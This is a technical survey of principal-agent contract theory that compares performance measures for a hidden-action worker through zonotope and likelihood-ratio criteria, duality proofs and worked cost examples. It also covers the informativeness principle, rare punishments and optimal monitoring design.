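E2 costs the firm less than E1 with a risk-neutral worker, but slightly more with the square-root worker. An R is stronger evidence under E2, but when the worker does what the firm wants, it comes up only 40 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent under E1. This probability, p, matters with the square-root worker because it appears in S. The audit that gives a verdict one time in a hundred costs the firm 2.25 on average with a risk-neutral worker, less than E1 or E2. With the square-root worker, the firm has to pay 62,500 after an R, which costs it 562.5 on average.

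E3 and E2 cost the same when the worker is risk neutral, but E3 costs 13 per cent less when the worker is risk averse. A small payment after a weak R lets the firm cut the bonus after a strong R from 44.4 to 33.7. A payment after E2's blank would not allow a similar cut because it adds nothing to the gap.

The comparison between E1 and E2 also depends on the target and on the outside option, even though the worker's utility function stays the same:

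| Expected payment | a = 1, outside option 0 | a = 0.6, outside option 0 | a = 1, outside option 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 17.5 | 4.86 | 41.25 |
| E2 | 17.8 | 4.48 | 39.56 |
| E3 | 15.5 | 4.00 | 39.31 |
| State observed | 4 | 0.86 | 36 |

At an effort of 0.6, the project ends up on the left 40 per cent of the time, and when it does, the firm pays out by mistake more often under E1 than under E2. These extra payments make E2 cheaper at this effort, and E2 is also cheaper at every other effort below 11/12.

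An outside option of 5 favours E2 for a different reason. The worker now needs an expected utility of 6 from his pay, so the firm can create part of the gap by paying him less after an L instead of more after an R. Under E2, an L is four times as likely when the state is left as when it is right, and a worker who chooses a = 1 sees one only a tenth of the time. The firm gives him utility 0.67 after L, 6 after the blank and 7.33 after R. A high outside option eliminated the difference between the measures for a risk-neutral worker, but the difference remains here because the firm has to compensate the worker for any variation in his pay.

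E3 is the cheapest of the three measures in every column. Its zonotope contains those of E1 and E2, and Xia proves that this guarantees a lower cost with every risk-averse agent.

### Why risk aversion works like a floor and a cap

A set built from bounded payments settles the comparison even though the principal is free to pay any amount. According to Xia, this is because risk aversion in effect bounds utility on both sides. An agent's utility may rise so slowly beyond some level of pay that a larger bonus hardly motivates him. A large fine may hurt him so much that the principal has to raise the rest of his pay to keep him in the job.

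Suppose a worker gains one unit of utility from each unit of money between 0 and 6, gains half a unit from each one above 6, and loses two for each unit of fine. He is risk neutral over pay between 0 and 6, and risk averse over gambles that can take his pay outside that range. His outside option is 2.5, and there is no limit on what the firm can pay or fine him. With E1, the firm pays him 5 after R. His pay stays between 0 and 6, and the firm's expected payment is 3.5, the first-best cost.

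With E2, the utilities after R and L must differ by 20/3, which is more than the band allows. The firm's best option is to pay the worker 6 after R and 7/3 after the blank, and to fine him 1/3 after L, for an expected payment of 3.53. The loss is small because the worker's utility has only mild kinks, but it has the same cause as E2's failure under a cap of 6.

Xia proves that E ranks above E' in the zonotope order if and only if E costs no more than E' in every hidden-action problem, whatever the agent's concave utility function and whatever limits apply to payments. The same equivalence holds if one considers only problems with limited liability, only those with a cap, only those with both, or only those with neither. A principal can therefore check whether E costs no more than E' for every risk-averse agent by comparing them only for risk-neutral agents whose pay has a floor and a cap.

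### Why a larger zonotope lowers the cost

Xia's proof uses the principal's affordable set, which contains every state-dependent utility x that some contract can deliver within a budget for the average wage bill. This set depends on the experiment, the state distribution m0 that the target action induces, the agent's utility function, and the budget. By Xia's Lemma 1, E ranks above E' in the zonotope order exactly when E's affordable set contains that of E' for every m0, utility function and budget. This means that delivering any x costs no more under E than under E'.

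The affordable sets are convex. If the principal averages the payments of two affordable contracts, the resulting contract is also affordable. Because u is concave, this contract gives the agent at least the average of the two utilities after each realization. The principal can then reduce the payments until he gets exactly that average.

As with zonotopes, we can pick a direction b and ask how far the affordable set extends that way. Let w_m = m0 · E_m be the probability of realization m under the target action, and let z_m = (b · E_m)/w_m. If each unit of expected payment carries a price of η, the principal's problem separates into one choice of payment for each realization:

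```
max over t of  [ b · E u(t)  −  η m0 · E t ]   =   w_1 φ(z_1)  +  ...  +  w_M φ(z_M)

where   φ(z)  =  max over permitted payments t of  [ z u(t) − η t ]
```

For each fixed t, z u(t) − η t is a straight line in z. Since φ is the maximum of these lines, it is convex. The agent's attitude to risk now enters only through φ, and the experiment only through the w's and z's.

Zonotope inclusion lets us compare this expression under the two experiments. The previous section's formula for how far a zonotope extends in a given direction, applied to b − αm0, shows that, for any number α, the average of max(0, z − α) is at least as large under E as under E'. These hinge functions are zero up to α and then rise with slope one. The average of z is the same under both experiments because the rows of each matrix sum to one.

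Any convex function is the sum of a straight line and positive multiples of hinges, or a limit of such sums. An inequality that holds for every hinge therefore holds for every convex function, a fact that Xia takes from work by Karamata and by Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya in the 1930s. So the average of φ(z) is at least as large under E as under E', and the affordable set of E extends at least as far in every direction as that of E'.

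The principal can therefore deliver any x with E at no greater cost than with E', and the agent responds to x in the same way. These steps still hold with a floor or a cap, since it only restricts the payments over which φ takes its maximum.

The function φ also accounts for the difference between the cone and zonotope orders. Set η = 1, and suppose payments cannot be negative:

| Agent | φ(z) | What counts about an experiment |
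|---|---|---|
| Risk neutral, no cap | 0 if z ≤ 1, otherwise infinite | only whether a realization with z above 1 exists |
| Risk neutral, cap B | B times max(0, z − 1) | how often z exceeds 1, and by how much |
| Utility √t, no cap | z²/4 if z > 0, otherwise 0 | every positive z, with large ones weighing more |

For the firm's project with a = 1, choosing b to widen the gap makes z_m proportional to 1 − 1/L. S in the firm's cost formula is the average of the squared positive part of 1 − 1/L.

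### Why no weaker condition is enough

Inclusion of the zonotopes is necessary for the class of all hidden-action problems because it is already necessary for those with a risk-neutral agent and a floor and a cap on payments. Xia also claims that it remains necessary when the principal faces no limits on payments. The proof uses a sequence of utility functions that equal the payment t between 0 and B, with slope 1/i above B and slope i below 0. As i grows, the utility becomes flatter above B and steeper below 0. Xia argues that the principal's cost therefore approaches what it would be under limited liability and a cap of B.

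It does not, because even a tiny fine now hurts the worker a great deal. Suppose the firm uses E1, the outside option is zero and the cap is at least 5. The firm can fine the worker 2.5/i after L, which lowers his utility by 2.5, and pay him 2.5 after R. The gap between the states is then 2, and he is just willing to accept the job. As i grows, the firm's expected payment rises towards 1.75, whereas it would pay 3.5 under limited liability.

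Xia's conclusion is nevertheless correct, and a single utility function of this kind is enough to prove it. Take an agent who, like the worker with the band from 0 to 6, is risk neutral between 0 and B, and whose utility has a smaller slope above B and a larger one below 0. The payment h(v) that gives him utility v then equals v inside the band and exceeds v outside it. Suppose the principal can produce some x with payments inside the band under E' but not under E. Let the job be flexible, with marginal costs at the target m0 equal to x, and set the outside option so that the agent accepts only if his expected utility from pay is at least m0 · x.

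Under E', the principal delivers x with payments inside the band and pays m0 · x on average. Under E, she must deliver x + k(1, ..., 1) for some k ≥ 0. If k > 0, she pays at least m0 · x + k. If k = 0, at least one utility lies outside the band, so she pays more than m0 · x. E is therefore more expensive or cannot implement the target. The contract under E' pays between 0 and B after every realization, so the argument holds whether or not the problem includes limited liability or a cap of B.

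If a ranking of experiments must hold for every concave utility function, many pairs cannot be ranked, including E1 and E2. Assumptions about the agent's preferences make it possible to rank some of these pairs. *Auditing Policies and Information Systems in Principal-Agent Analysis* compares the information that different auditing policies generate, and finds that the usual test, which compares the spread of their likelihood ratios, seldom ranks two policies. A less demanding test can often rank them if the third derivative of h has the same sign everywhere.

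### A proof by duality

Chen arrives at the zonotope order independently. An experiment is "more flexible" than another if it can implement every action that the other can, and "more effective" if it does so at no higher cost. Theorem 2 in Chen combines the two results on bounded payments from the previous section. It shows that the two properties are equivalent to each other and to inclusion of the zonotopes.

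This equivalence depends on the bounds. Without a cap, the two versions of the owner's pass-or-fail test implement the same actions at very different costs.

The target in Chen can be a mix of actions, such as working and shirking, and the agent must then be indifferent between them. If the target mixes all the actions, this indifference fixes x up to a constant, as in a flexible job.

Where Xia compares the cost of each x separately, Chen uses the dual of the whole contracting problem. The idea is to put a price on each constraint and find a lower bound on what any contract must cost. In the firm's problem with a square-root worker, suppose the firm values each unit of gap between the states at λ. For any contract whose gap is at least 2,

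```
expected payment   ≥   expected payment  −  λ (gap − 2)   ≥   2λ  −  λ² S / 4
```

The last step minimizes separately over the utility after each realization. Under E1, S is 0.229 and the bound reaches its maximum of 17.5 at λ = 17.5. This maximum equals the cost of the cheapest contract. E3 has a larger S, so its bound is lower at every positive λ.

The general problem has one multiplier for each incentive constraint and one for participation. For given multipliers, the lower bound on the principal's cost is a constant that does not depend on the experiment, minus the average of a convex function like φ. The function's argument is again a weighted sum of the entries in a column, divided by the probability of that realization. If E has a larger zonotope than E', this average is at least as large under E, so the bound is no higher under E than under E' for any multipliers. The highest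 bound over all multipliers is therefore no higher under E either.

The last step, concluding that the costs rank the same way as the bounds, requires strong duality, meaning that the highest lower bound equals the lowest cost. Strong duality holds if some contract satisfies every constraint with strict inequality. No contract does so in a flexible job whose target gives every state positive probability, because x must equal the marginal costs plus a constant.

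Chen treats such problems separately, but the ranking still holds. If the agent's cost of the target action is reduced by a small amount ε, any contract that satisfied the incentive and participation constraints now satisfies them with ε to spare, so the duality argument ranks the two experiments. As ε shrinks to zero, each experiment's cost converges to its cost in the original problem, since payments lie between fixed bounds.

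If likelihood ratios are unbounded, there may be no cheapest contract. Mirrlees gave an example in which extreme results are very unlikely but show almost for certain that the agent shirked. The principal can threaten to punish the agent after such results, and as she makes the punishment harsher and rarer, her cost falls towards the first-best cost without reaching it. For experiments with a continuum of realizations, Xia avoids this problem by assuming that likelihood ratios are bounded.

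That assumption does not always guarantee a cheapest contract. Swinkels and Moroni, in *Existence and non existence in the moral hazard problem*, give a new class of counterexamples that do not depend on unbounded likelihood ratios. If utility falls to minus infinity at a finite level of wealth, as ln(w) does at zero, no optimal contract exists for some specifications of the agent's effort cost. Chen cites these examples as cases where strong duality fails. If utility falls to minus infinity only as wealth does, an optimal contract exists for every effort cost only if the agent continues to dislike risk as his losses grow.

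The ranking holds even when no cheapest contract exists. If the principal can match every contract under E' with one under E that costs no more, then the lowest cost she can approach is no higher under E than under E'.

### Lotteries and a risk-averse principal

The principal gains nothing from lotteries when u is concave, but a lottery can cost less than a sure payment if the agent likes risk over some range of payments. Suppose his utility from a payment t is t² and payments are capped at 10. A sure payment of 5 gives him a utility of 25, and so does a one-in-four chance of 10, which costs 2.5 on average. With lotteries, each unit of utility costs the principal 0.1 on average, so the agent can be treated as risk neutral.

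Chen allows for arbitrary attitudes to risk on both sides by using an effective disutility function. This function gives the principal's smallest expected loss from providing the agent with each level of utility when she can use lotteries. It is convex even if the utility functions are not, since she can randomize between two ways of paying. Given separable preferences, the duality argument requires only this convexity.

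Xia's proof uses the concavity of u only once, to show that the affordable sets are convex. If the principal can pay with lotteries, she can also randomize between two affordable contracts, which makes the sets convex whatever the shape of u. The rest of the proof is unchanged.

The same analysis covers a risk-averse principal if we measure each payment by the loss it causes her rather than by its amount. In these units she is risk neutral, and the agent's utility becomes a different function of the payment. For example, suppose the worker is risk neutral but paying him t causes the firm a loss of t², perhaps because it has to borrow at rising rates. A loss of ℓ then gives the worker utility √ℓ, which is the problem in the first table. The firm pays 5 after R with E1, for an expected loss of 17.5, and 20/3 after R with E2, for an expected loss of 17.8. E1 is therefore better for this firm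 even though the worker is risk neutral.

If the principal and the agent have the same attitude to risk, the agent's utility is proportional to the principal's loss, and both parties are risk neutral in the new units. Xia concludes that the cone order then ranks experiments by expected loss under limited liability, even when both parties dislike risk. The frequency of good evidence matters only when their attitudes differ.

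### From cost to profit

So far the target action has been fixed, but a principal who acquires a better measure may also want more effort. Suppose the firm earns a fixed sum whenever the project ends up on the right, and the square-root worker's outside option is zero. The firm chooses the effort that maximizes its profit under each measure:

| Value of a project that ends up on the right | Profit with E1 | Profit with E2 | Profit with E3 |
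|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.17 (effort 0.38) | 2.44 (effort 0.40) | 2.60 (effort 0.43) |
| 60 | 42.5 (effort 1) | 42.2 (effort 1) | 44.5 (effort 1) |

A firm with modest stakes prefers E2 to E1 because it wants an effort well below 11/12, while a firm with high stakes prefers E1 because it wants full effort. Both firms prefer E3 to E1 and E2.

Xia proves that the zonotope order ranks experiments by profit as well as by cost, both for risk-neutral agents with a floor and a cap and for all concave utility functions. To prove that zonotope inclusion is necessary, Xia again uses a principal who values one action highly and all others at zero.

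Such preferences are unusual when the agent can choose any distribution over states, because they assign no value to a distribution that differs from the target by even a fraction of a per cent. A firm that earns a fixed amount in each state values similar distributions almost equally. The construction therefore does not show whether inclusion of the zonotopes is also necessary for such firms.

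## Earlier criteria based on likelihood ratios

The zonotope order has to hold for every job, so it leaves many pairs of measures unranked. Economists had earlier compared measures for a narrower class of jobs, in which the agent chooses a single level of effort. Holmstrom (2018) calls this the one-dimensional effort model and traces it to papers by Wilson, Ross, Mirrlees and others from 1969 to 1975.

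### Paying in proportion to the score

Write w_m(a) for the probability of realization m when effort is a, and w_m'(a) for the rate at which that probability changes as effort rises. The first-order approach replaces the full incentive constraint with a local condition on effort:

```
w_1'(a0) v_1  +  ...  +  w_M'(a0) v_M   =   C'(a0)
```

The score of a realization, s_m = w_m'(a0) / w_m(a0), is the relative rate of change in its probability as effort rises from a0. A small increase Δ in effort multiplies that probability by the likelihood ratio between the two effort levels, which is about 1 + s_m Δ.

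Now let the principal put a price λ on the participation constraint and a price μ on the local incentive condition. If she raises the agent's utility after realization m by a small unit, her expected payment rises by w_m h'(v_m), where h(v) is the payment that delivers utility v. The change is worth λw_m to her for participation and μw_m' for incentives. At the cheapest contract, the cost equals the benefit. Since h' is the inverse of marginal utility, dividing by w_m gives the pay formula in Holmstrom, here for a risk-neutral principal:

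```
1 / u'(t_m)   =   λ  +  μ s_m
```

A risk-averse agent's marginal utility falls as his pay rises, and Holmstrom proves that μ is positive, so pay rises with the score. If a floor or a cap rules out the payment in the formula, the principal pays the floor or the cap instead.

For the square-root worker, the left-hand side is twice his utility from the payment, so his utility is linear in the score. In the firm's project at a = 1, E2 has scores of 0.75 for R, 0 for the blank and −3 for L. With an outside option of 5, the firm gives the worker utility 6 + 1.78 × score, which is 7.33 after R, 6 after the blank and 0.67 after L, as in the previous section. With an outside option of zero, the participation constraint does not bind and λ is zero, so the firm pays only after realizations with positive scores.

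Holmstrom's example is a repairman whose effort a determines the average time a machine runs before it breaks down. His utility is 2√t − a², where t is his pay. If the running time x follows an exponential distribution with mean a, its score is (x − a)/a². In one numerical case, the owner induces an effort of 1/2 and pays (x/2 + 1/4)². The repairman gets 1/16 if the machine breaks down immediately and 9/16 if it runs for one unit of time, twice the average. If the owner could see his effort, she would pay a flat 1/4 and ask for an effort of 1.

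### Adding a signal to an existing measure

Holmstrom's informativeness principle concerns a principal who already bases pay on a measure x and could also observe a signal y. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2019) restates the result for a risk-averse agent with separable preferences when the first-order approach is valid. Under these assumptions, y has no value for implementing a given effort level if and only if the score of the pair (x, y) depends on x alone. If this holds at every effort level, x is a sufficient statistic for the pair, meaning that the distribution of y given x does not depend on effort.

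Suppose the repairman's machine can also break down because of a part he does not look after. For any given running time, the score is 1/a higher if that part caused the breakdown. The owner should therefore find out which part failed and pay him more when the failure was not his responsibility.

Even a very noisy signal has some value. Suppose pay initially depends only on x, and for some x the score is higher after one value of y than after another. The principal can raise the agent's utility slightly after the value with the higher score and lower it after the other, keeping its average the same. The gain in incentives is proportional to the size of the change, but the cost of the extra risk is proportional to its square, so a small enough change always benefits the principal.

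The value may still be tiny. If no limit on pay binds, the firm's expected payment to the square-root worker at a = 1 is

```
(1 + outside option)²   +   4 / (variance of the score)
```

With an outside option of 5, the firm's cost is 41.25 under E1, whose scores have a variance of 0.762. Adding an independent test that is right 51 per cent of the time raises the variance to 0.7647 and saves the firm about 0.02. Knowing the strength of E1's verdicts saves much more. A strong R has a score of 0.75 and a weak R a score of 0.33, and a firm that can tell them apart has E3, under which its cost is 39.31.

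As Xia points out, the principle compares two measures only when one contains all the signals of the other. E1 and E2 do not meet this condition.

Limits on pay can make an informative signal worthless. With an outside option of zero, the firm pays nothing after either a strong or a weak L, so distinguishing between them would save it nothing. In an NBER working paper, Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb study contracts with both a floor and a cap on pay. Under these contracts, if higher output is always better evidence of effort, the principal values information most at intermediate levels of output.

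Conversely, a risk-averse principal may want a signal that carries no information about effort. *Information, Risk Sharing and Incentives in Agency Problems* (Xie, 2015) shows that she gains from adding the outcome to the contract unless the existing measure already reveals it, because she can then share the risk of a bad outcome with the agent. The zonotope order does not capture this benefit either, since it applies to a risk-averse principal only if her loss from a payment does not depend on the outcome.

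### Kim's criterion

Holmstrom suspected that a signal is more valuable the more variation it causes in the score, but he thought this was difficult to formalize and that, in general, signals could be compared only with Blackwell's order. *Efficiency of an Information System in an Agency Model* (Kim, 1995) uses this variation to compare signals. It shows that one signal is at least as good as another for implementing a given effort level if the first signal's distribution of scores is a mean-preserving spread of the second's. The means are always equal because probabilities sum to one, so the changes in them sum to zero.

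The duality argument from the previous section explains why spread lowers cost. For given prices λ and μ, the lower bound on the cost of any contract is

```
λ (C(a0) + outside option)  +  μ C'(a0)  −  [ w_1 ψ(λ + μ s_1)  +  ...  +  w_M ψ(λ + μ s_M) ]

where   ψ(z)  =  max over v of  [ z v − h(v) ]
```

Since ψ is convex, a more spread-out score raises the sum in square brackets, which lowers the bound and therefore the cost. Only the variance mattered for the square-root worker above because ψ is quadratic in that case. Kim used a different method to prove that greater spread is sufficient. Xie uses the duality argument, from a 2007 paper by Jewitt, to show that it is also necessary.

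In the firm's project at a = 1, E1 has scores of 0.571 and −1.333 with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. The scores of E2 are 0.75, 0 and −3, with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. To compare their spread, we calculate the average excess of the score over a series of thresholds, counting lower scores as zero:

| Threshold | E1 | E2 | E3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
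| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

E1 has the larger excess over 0 and E2 the larger excess over 0.5, so Kim's criterion does not rank them. This fits the costs for the square-root worker. E1 was slightly cheaper with an outside option of zero, when negative scores did not affect pay. E2 was cheaper with an outside option of 5, when its very low score for L let the firm punish the worker only rarely. E3's scores are at least as spread out as those of E1 and of E2.

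Choosing a different target effort does not help, because at every effort level the score's average excess over 0 is 0.4 under E1 and 0.3 under E2, but an R has a higher score under E2.

In 2001 Demougin and Fluet gave an equivalent test based on the worst results. For each fraction of results, taken from the lowest score up, it measures how quickly more effort reduces their probability. For the worst 10 per cent, the rate is 0.13 under E1 and 0.30 under E2. For the worst 30 per cent, it is 0.40 under E1 but still 0.30 under E2, because effort does not change the probability of a blank under E2.

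### When the local condition is not enough

The first-order approach is valid for the firm's project because the probability of each realization is linear in effort and the worker's cost is convex. In other jobs, it may be valid only under strong assumptions.

Kirkegaard (2013), in *Local Incentive Compatibility in Moral Hazard Problems*, gives a simple account of Rogerson's conditions, which are the best known. He measures effort by its cost and assumes that the agent's utility from pay rises with output. He then replaces F(x|a), the probability that output is at most x given effort a, with its tangent line at the target effort, so that each extra unit of effort changes the probabilities by the same amount. If the local condition holds, the agent's expected payoff calculated from the tangent line is the same at all effort levels. If F is convex in effort, the tangent line lies below it and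 understates the chance of low output. The agent's true payoff from any other effort level is therefore no higher than his payoff from the target.

Convexity means that effort has diminishing returns in preventing low output. If output is effort plus random noise, convexity requires the density of the noise to increase over its whole range, which rules out most standard distributions. Jewitt weakened this condition in 1988, but his result also requires the agent's utility from pay to be concave in output. *The no-upward-crossing condition, comparative statics, and the moral-hazard problem* (Chade and Swinkels, 2020) simplifies Jewitt's result for a class that includes the distributions economists commonly use. If utility is increasing and concave in output, it is enough for expected output to be less convex in effort than the agent's cost.

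Without such a condition, Kim's criterion can rank the wrong measure first. Suppose the firm can replace E1 with a test that responds to effort directly, and that the worker passes with probability 0.6 + 0.1a⁵. At a = 1, he passes 70 per cent of the time, the same as the probability of R under E1. The probability of a pass rises with effort at a rate of 0.5 there, compared with 0.4 for R. The test's scores are therefore more spread out, and a bonus of 4 units of utility satisfies the local condition. But a worker who makes no effort passes 60 per cent of the time. With a bonus of 4, he would give up only 0.4 in expected bonus and save an effort cost of 1, so the bonus has to be 10 to make effort worthwhile. With an outside option of zero and no fines, the firm pays the square-root worker 70 on average with this test and 17.5 with E1.

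The informativeness principle fails in similar cases. Chaigneau and colleagues describe an agent who can invest in a sound project, shirk, or invest in a far-fetched project that serves his own research interests. Records of his office hours show whether he shirked. If the far-fetched project tempts him more than shirking does, the records are worthless, because he comes to the office for either project.

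Even a signal that is informative about every alternative action can have no value. This can happen when several incentive constraints bind, because a change in pay that relaxes one may tighten another by the same amount. Chaigneau and colleagues prove that it happens only for a set of parameters with measure zero.

*Limited liability, the first-order approach, and the ranking of information systems* shows that Kim's criterion can also be too strict. When limited liability binds, one measure can be cheaper than another even if its scores are not a spread of the other's. For example, suppose a new measure shows R with probability 0.6 if the state is right and 0.2 if it is left, and otherwise shows L. Its scores at a = 1 are 0.67 and −1, so neither its score distribution nor E1's is a spread of the other. But if the outside option is zero, the firm gives the worker 5 units of utility after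 an R under either measure. It pays this bonus 60 per cent of the time with the new measure and 70 per cent with E1, so the new measure is cheaper whatever the worker's utility function.

### Rare and severe punishments

If scores have no lower limit, the principal may have no cheapest contract, as in the example by Mirrlees mentioned earlier. Suppose a worker's output is his effort plus standard normal noise. Effort a lowers his utility by a², the target is a = 1, and his utility from money has no lower limit. The firm pays a fixed wage but cuts his utility by K if output falls below some threshold. More effort lowers the probability of punishment at a rate equal to the normal density at the threshold, so K has to be 2 divided by that density.

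| Threshold | Probability of punishment at a = 1 | Size of punishment K | Average loss of utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 below the target | 2.3 per cent | 37 | 0.84 |
| 4 below the target | 0.003 per cent | 14,900 | 0.47 |
| 6 below the target | one in a billion | 330 million | 0.32 |

The fixed wage has to compensate the worker for his average loss from punishments. As the firm lowers the threshold, this loss shrinks towards zero and the wage falls towards the first-best cost. The firm can always find a cheaper contract but never reaches that cost, because a wage without punishment gives the worker no reason to make an effort.

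The pay formula fails in the same example. The score is output minus 1, so λ + μs is negative when output is low enough, but the inverse of marginal utility is always positive. The repairman's contract does not have this problem because his score is never below −1/a.

Holmstrom avoids the problem by requiring payments to lie between limits set by the agent's and the principal's wealth. Chen also bounds payments, but shows that the comparison of experiments still holds if each contract has its own bounds. Xia bounds likelihood ratios. For signals with a continuum of realizations, this means that for every pair of states, the ratio of any realization's densities in the two states must stay below some limit.

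If no realization is more than R times as likely under a deviation as under the target action, a punishment that imposes an average loss of z on an agent who takes the target action imposes an average loss of at most Rz on one who deviates. To create a difference of g between these losses, the principal must impose an average loss of at least g/(R − 1) on the agent who takes the target action. Under E1, L is 7/3 times as likely if the state is left as if it is right, so a difference of 2 requires an average loss of at least 1.5. The punishment scheme therefore cannot bring the cost arbitrarily close to first-best.

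Normally distributed signals do not satisfy Xia's condition because the ratio of two normal densities with different means is unbounded. A firm can meet the condition by recording exact output only within a certain range and treating all results below the range as one realization and all results above it as another.

### One job or every job

The zonotope order is equivalent to the linear convex order, which assigns a number to each state and compares how much the number's expected value varies across realizations. Suppose the target gives every state positive probability, and let the number for state n be m_n'/m0_n, the relative change in that state's probability as effort rises. With prior m0, the expected value of this number after a realization is the realization's score. Kim's criterion therefore requires a larger spread only for this set of numbers, which the job determines, while the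 zonotope order requires it for every set.

A principal who knows the job can therefore rank more measures with Kim's criterion. Suppose the machine's owner can use inspection F, which shows only whether the machine runs, or inspection H, the noisy quality test. More effort moves the technician steadily from the quick service to the thorough one, with convex costs, and the owner wants the thorough service. The scores are −3 and 0.33 under F, and −0.16 and 0.13 under H. F's scores are more spread out, so F is at least as good for every risk-averse technician in this job. But if effort only made badly running machines run well, F's scores would both be zero and H would be better.

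Kim's criterion helps little when the technician can change the distribution over states in several directions, for example by choosing the risky repair. Each direction has its own scores, and the owner cannot tell in advance which deviations she must deter. The zonotope order covers all these deviations without assuming that the first-order approach is valid. Jewitt's 2007 paper had already allowed any number of actions, but it assumed strong duality, which Chen's proof does not require.

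Unlike the zonotope order, the pay formula describes the best contract. Holmstrom used it to explain deductibles in accident insurance. Suppose a driver's care affects the probability of an accident but not the size of the damage. Every accident then has the same score, whatever the damage, so a risk-neutral insurer should charge the driver a fixed amount per accident and cover the rest.

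## Choosing or commissioning the experiment

If the firm could have any measure for free, it would choose one that reveals the state. Such a measure has the identity matrix I, and every other experiment E' is a garbling of it because E' = IE'. It therefore ranks at the top of all four orders, and its feasible set is the largest under every limit on payments.

Whether a noisy experiment can do as well as full revelation depends on the limits on payments. With unrestricted payments, any experiment with full row rank has the same feasible set as full revelation. Under limited liability alone, an experiment has this feasible set if each state has a realization that occurs in no other state, even if that realization is rare. Inspection P, which reveals the machine's state half the time, meets this condition. With both a floor and a cap on payments, only full revelation has this feasible set, because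 two experiments with the same zonotope are garblings of each other.

This conclusion applies to what the principal learns about the agent's work, not to what she tells him about her own. In Kawamura (2026), *Contracting and Disclosure of Managerial Actions*, a manager chooses a productive action, and the return to the agent's effort depends on her choice. Telling him that she chose the action with the lower return to his effort discourages him, even if that effort would still be worth more than it costs. The best policy can therefore be to reveal her choice only sometimes.

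### What a better measure is worth

Information usually costs money, so the firm needs to know how much to pay for it. The most it should pay to switch measures is the resulting fall in the cost of implementing its target. For a = 1, with an outside option of zero and no fines, the values are as follows:

| Switch | Risk-neutral worker | Square-root worker |
|---|---|---|
| E1 to E2 | 0.83 | −0.28 |
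| E2 to E3 | 0 | 2.29 |
| E3 to observing the state | 0.67 | 11.48 |

A firm with a square-root worker would not switch from E1 to E2 even for free. The values also depend on the stakes. If a project that ends up on the right is worth only 10 to this firm, it would pay about 0.27 to move from E1 to E2 and about 0.16 to move from E2 to E3.

The firm may also be able to choose how often to measure. Suppose an inspection costs 16 and reveals a project's state, and the firm inspects a random share ε of its projects. To create a gap of 2 between the states, it must give the worker 2/ε units of utility whenever an inspection finds the project on the right.

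| Worker and limits on pay | Share inspected | Payment after a good inspection | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk neutral, no cap | as small as possible | grows without limit | falls towards 2 |
| Risk neutral, cap of 20 | 10 per cent | 20 | 3.6 |
| Square-root utility, no cap | 50 per cent | 16 | 16 |

With a risk-neutral worker, the firm's expected pay is 2 whatever share ε of projects it inspects, so it saves money by inspecting less and raising the bonus until it reaches the cap. With the square-root worker, expected pay is 4/ε, so inspecting less raises it. The total cost of pay and inspection, 4/ε + 16ε, is lowest at ε = 0.5. Inspecting every project would cost the firm a total of 18 with the risk-neutral worker and 20 with the square-root worker.

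### How the price of information should behave

Economists usually assume that a more informative experiment in Blackwell's sense costs at least as much to produce. Xia suggests a stronger requirement, that the cost should also rise with the column space, cone and zonotope orders, because one would expect an experiment that lowers agency costs across a whole class of problems to cost more.

Suppose, for example, that a supplier prices inspections P and Q of the technician's machine in proportion to how much each reduces the expected loss in the earlier problem of naming a state that is not the true one. Q reduces it by 1/3 and P by 1/6, so Q costs twice as much. This pricing is consistent with Blackwell's order, but no principal would buy Q, because P is cheaper and at least as good for every contract.

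A popular measure of information cost, the expected fall in entropy, satisfies the requirement for the zonotope order. Entropy is a sum with one term per state, and each term is a concave function of that state's posterior probability. An experiment that ranks higher in the linear convex order spreads out each of these probabilities at least as much as a lower-ranked one, so it reduces expected entropy by at least as much. By this measure, P provides 0.79 bits of information and Q provides 0.58.

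Only the zonotope order seems reasonable as a restriction on what information costs to produce. Inspecting one project in a hundred gives the same cone as inspecting all of them, so a price that rises with the cone order would have to be the same for both. The column space order would even require E1 to cost the same as a measure that is right 51 per cent of the time. The cone and column space orders describe what information is worth to particular principals.

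### Deciding how long to watch

In *Optimal Monitoring Design*, Georgiadis and Szentes (2020) let the principal design her performance measure almost without restriction. The agent chooses his effort a once. The principal then watches a process that drifts upwards at rate a with continuous random noise. Watching costs her 1 per unit of time, and she can decide when to stop based on what she has seen. She cannot pay the agent less than a minimum wage. She has to commit to her monitoring plan in advance, because she already knows what effort the contract will induce and would otherwise have no reason to watch.

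The score is the level of the process when the principal stops watching, minus the average level that the target effort would have produced by then. Georgiadis and Szentes show that the cheapest wage depends only on this score. By choosing when to stop, the principal can generate any distribution of scores with a mean of zero and a finite variance, and the shortest average watching time that generates it equals its variance. So she is choosing a distribution of scores at a price equal to its variance. As in Kim's criterion, more spread lowers the wage bill, but here it also raises the cost of watching.

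Let μ be the price on the local incentive condition, and ψ the convex function from the duality argument for Kim's criterion, now restricted to wages above the minimum. For a given μ, the principal wants the distribution of scores that maximizes

```
average of  [ ψ(μ s)  −  s² ]
```

The first term is what a score of s contributes to incentives, net of wages, and s² is the cost of generating it. Since the scores must average zero, the highest value the principal can reach is the height at s = 0 of the lowest concave curve lying above the function in brackets. Near zero, this curve is a straight line that touches the function at one negative and one positive score. She needs only those two scores, so she watches until the process is a set distance above or below its expected path. She pays the minimum wage if it is below and adds a fixed bonus if it is above.

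This argument takes μ as given, although μ depends on the distribution the principal chooses. To find a consistent pair, Georgiadis and Szentes treat the problem as a game in which the principal picks the distribution and an imaginary opponent picks μ. They prove that the game has exactly one equilibrium if the agent is risk averse enough. For utility functions of the form w^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where a higher γ means more risk aversion, γ must exceed 1/2. The result also holds for logarithmic utility and constant absolute risk aversion.

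For these utility functions, ψ(μs) grows in proportion to s^(1/γ), so the threshold for whether it outgrows s² is γ = 1/2. If γ is above 1/2, ψ(μs) grows more slowly than s², and very high scores are not worth their cost. If γ is below 1/2, ψ(μs) grows faster, and the principal always gains by making the bonus larger and rarer. Georgiadis and Szentes show that her cost then approaches the minimum wage, which they call the first best because their model has no participation constraint.

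That last result relies on the local incentive condition alone. An agent who makes no effort still receives at least the minimum wage. To make him work, the contract must raise his expected utility from pay by at least his cost of effort, so the principal's expected wage bill exceeds the minimum wage by at least a fixed amount.

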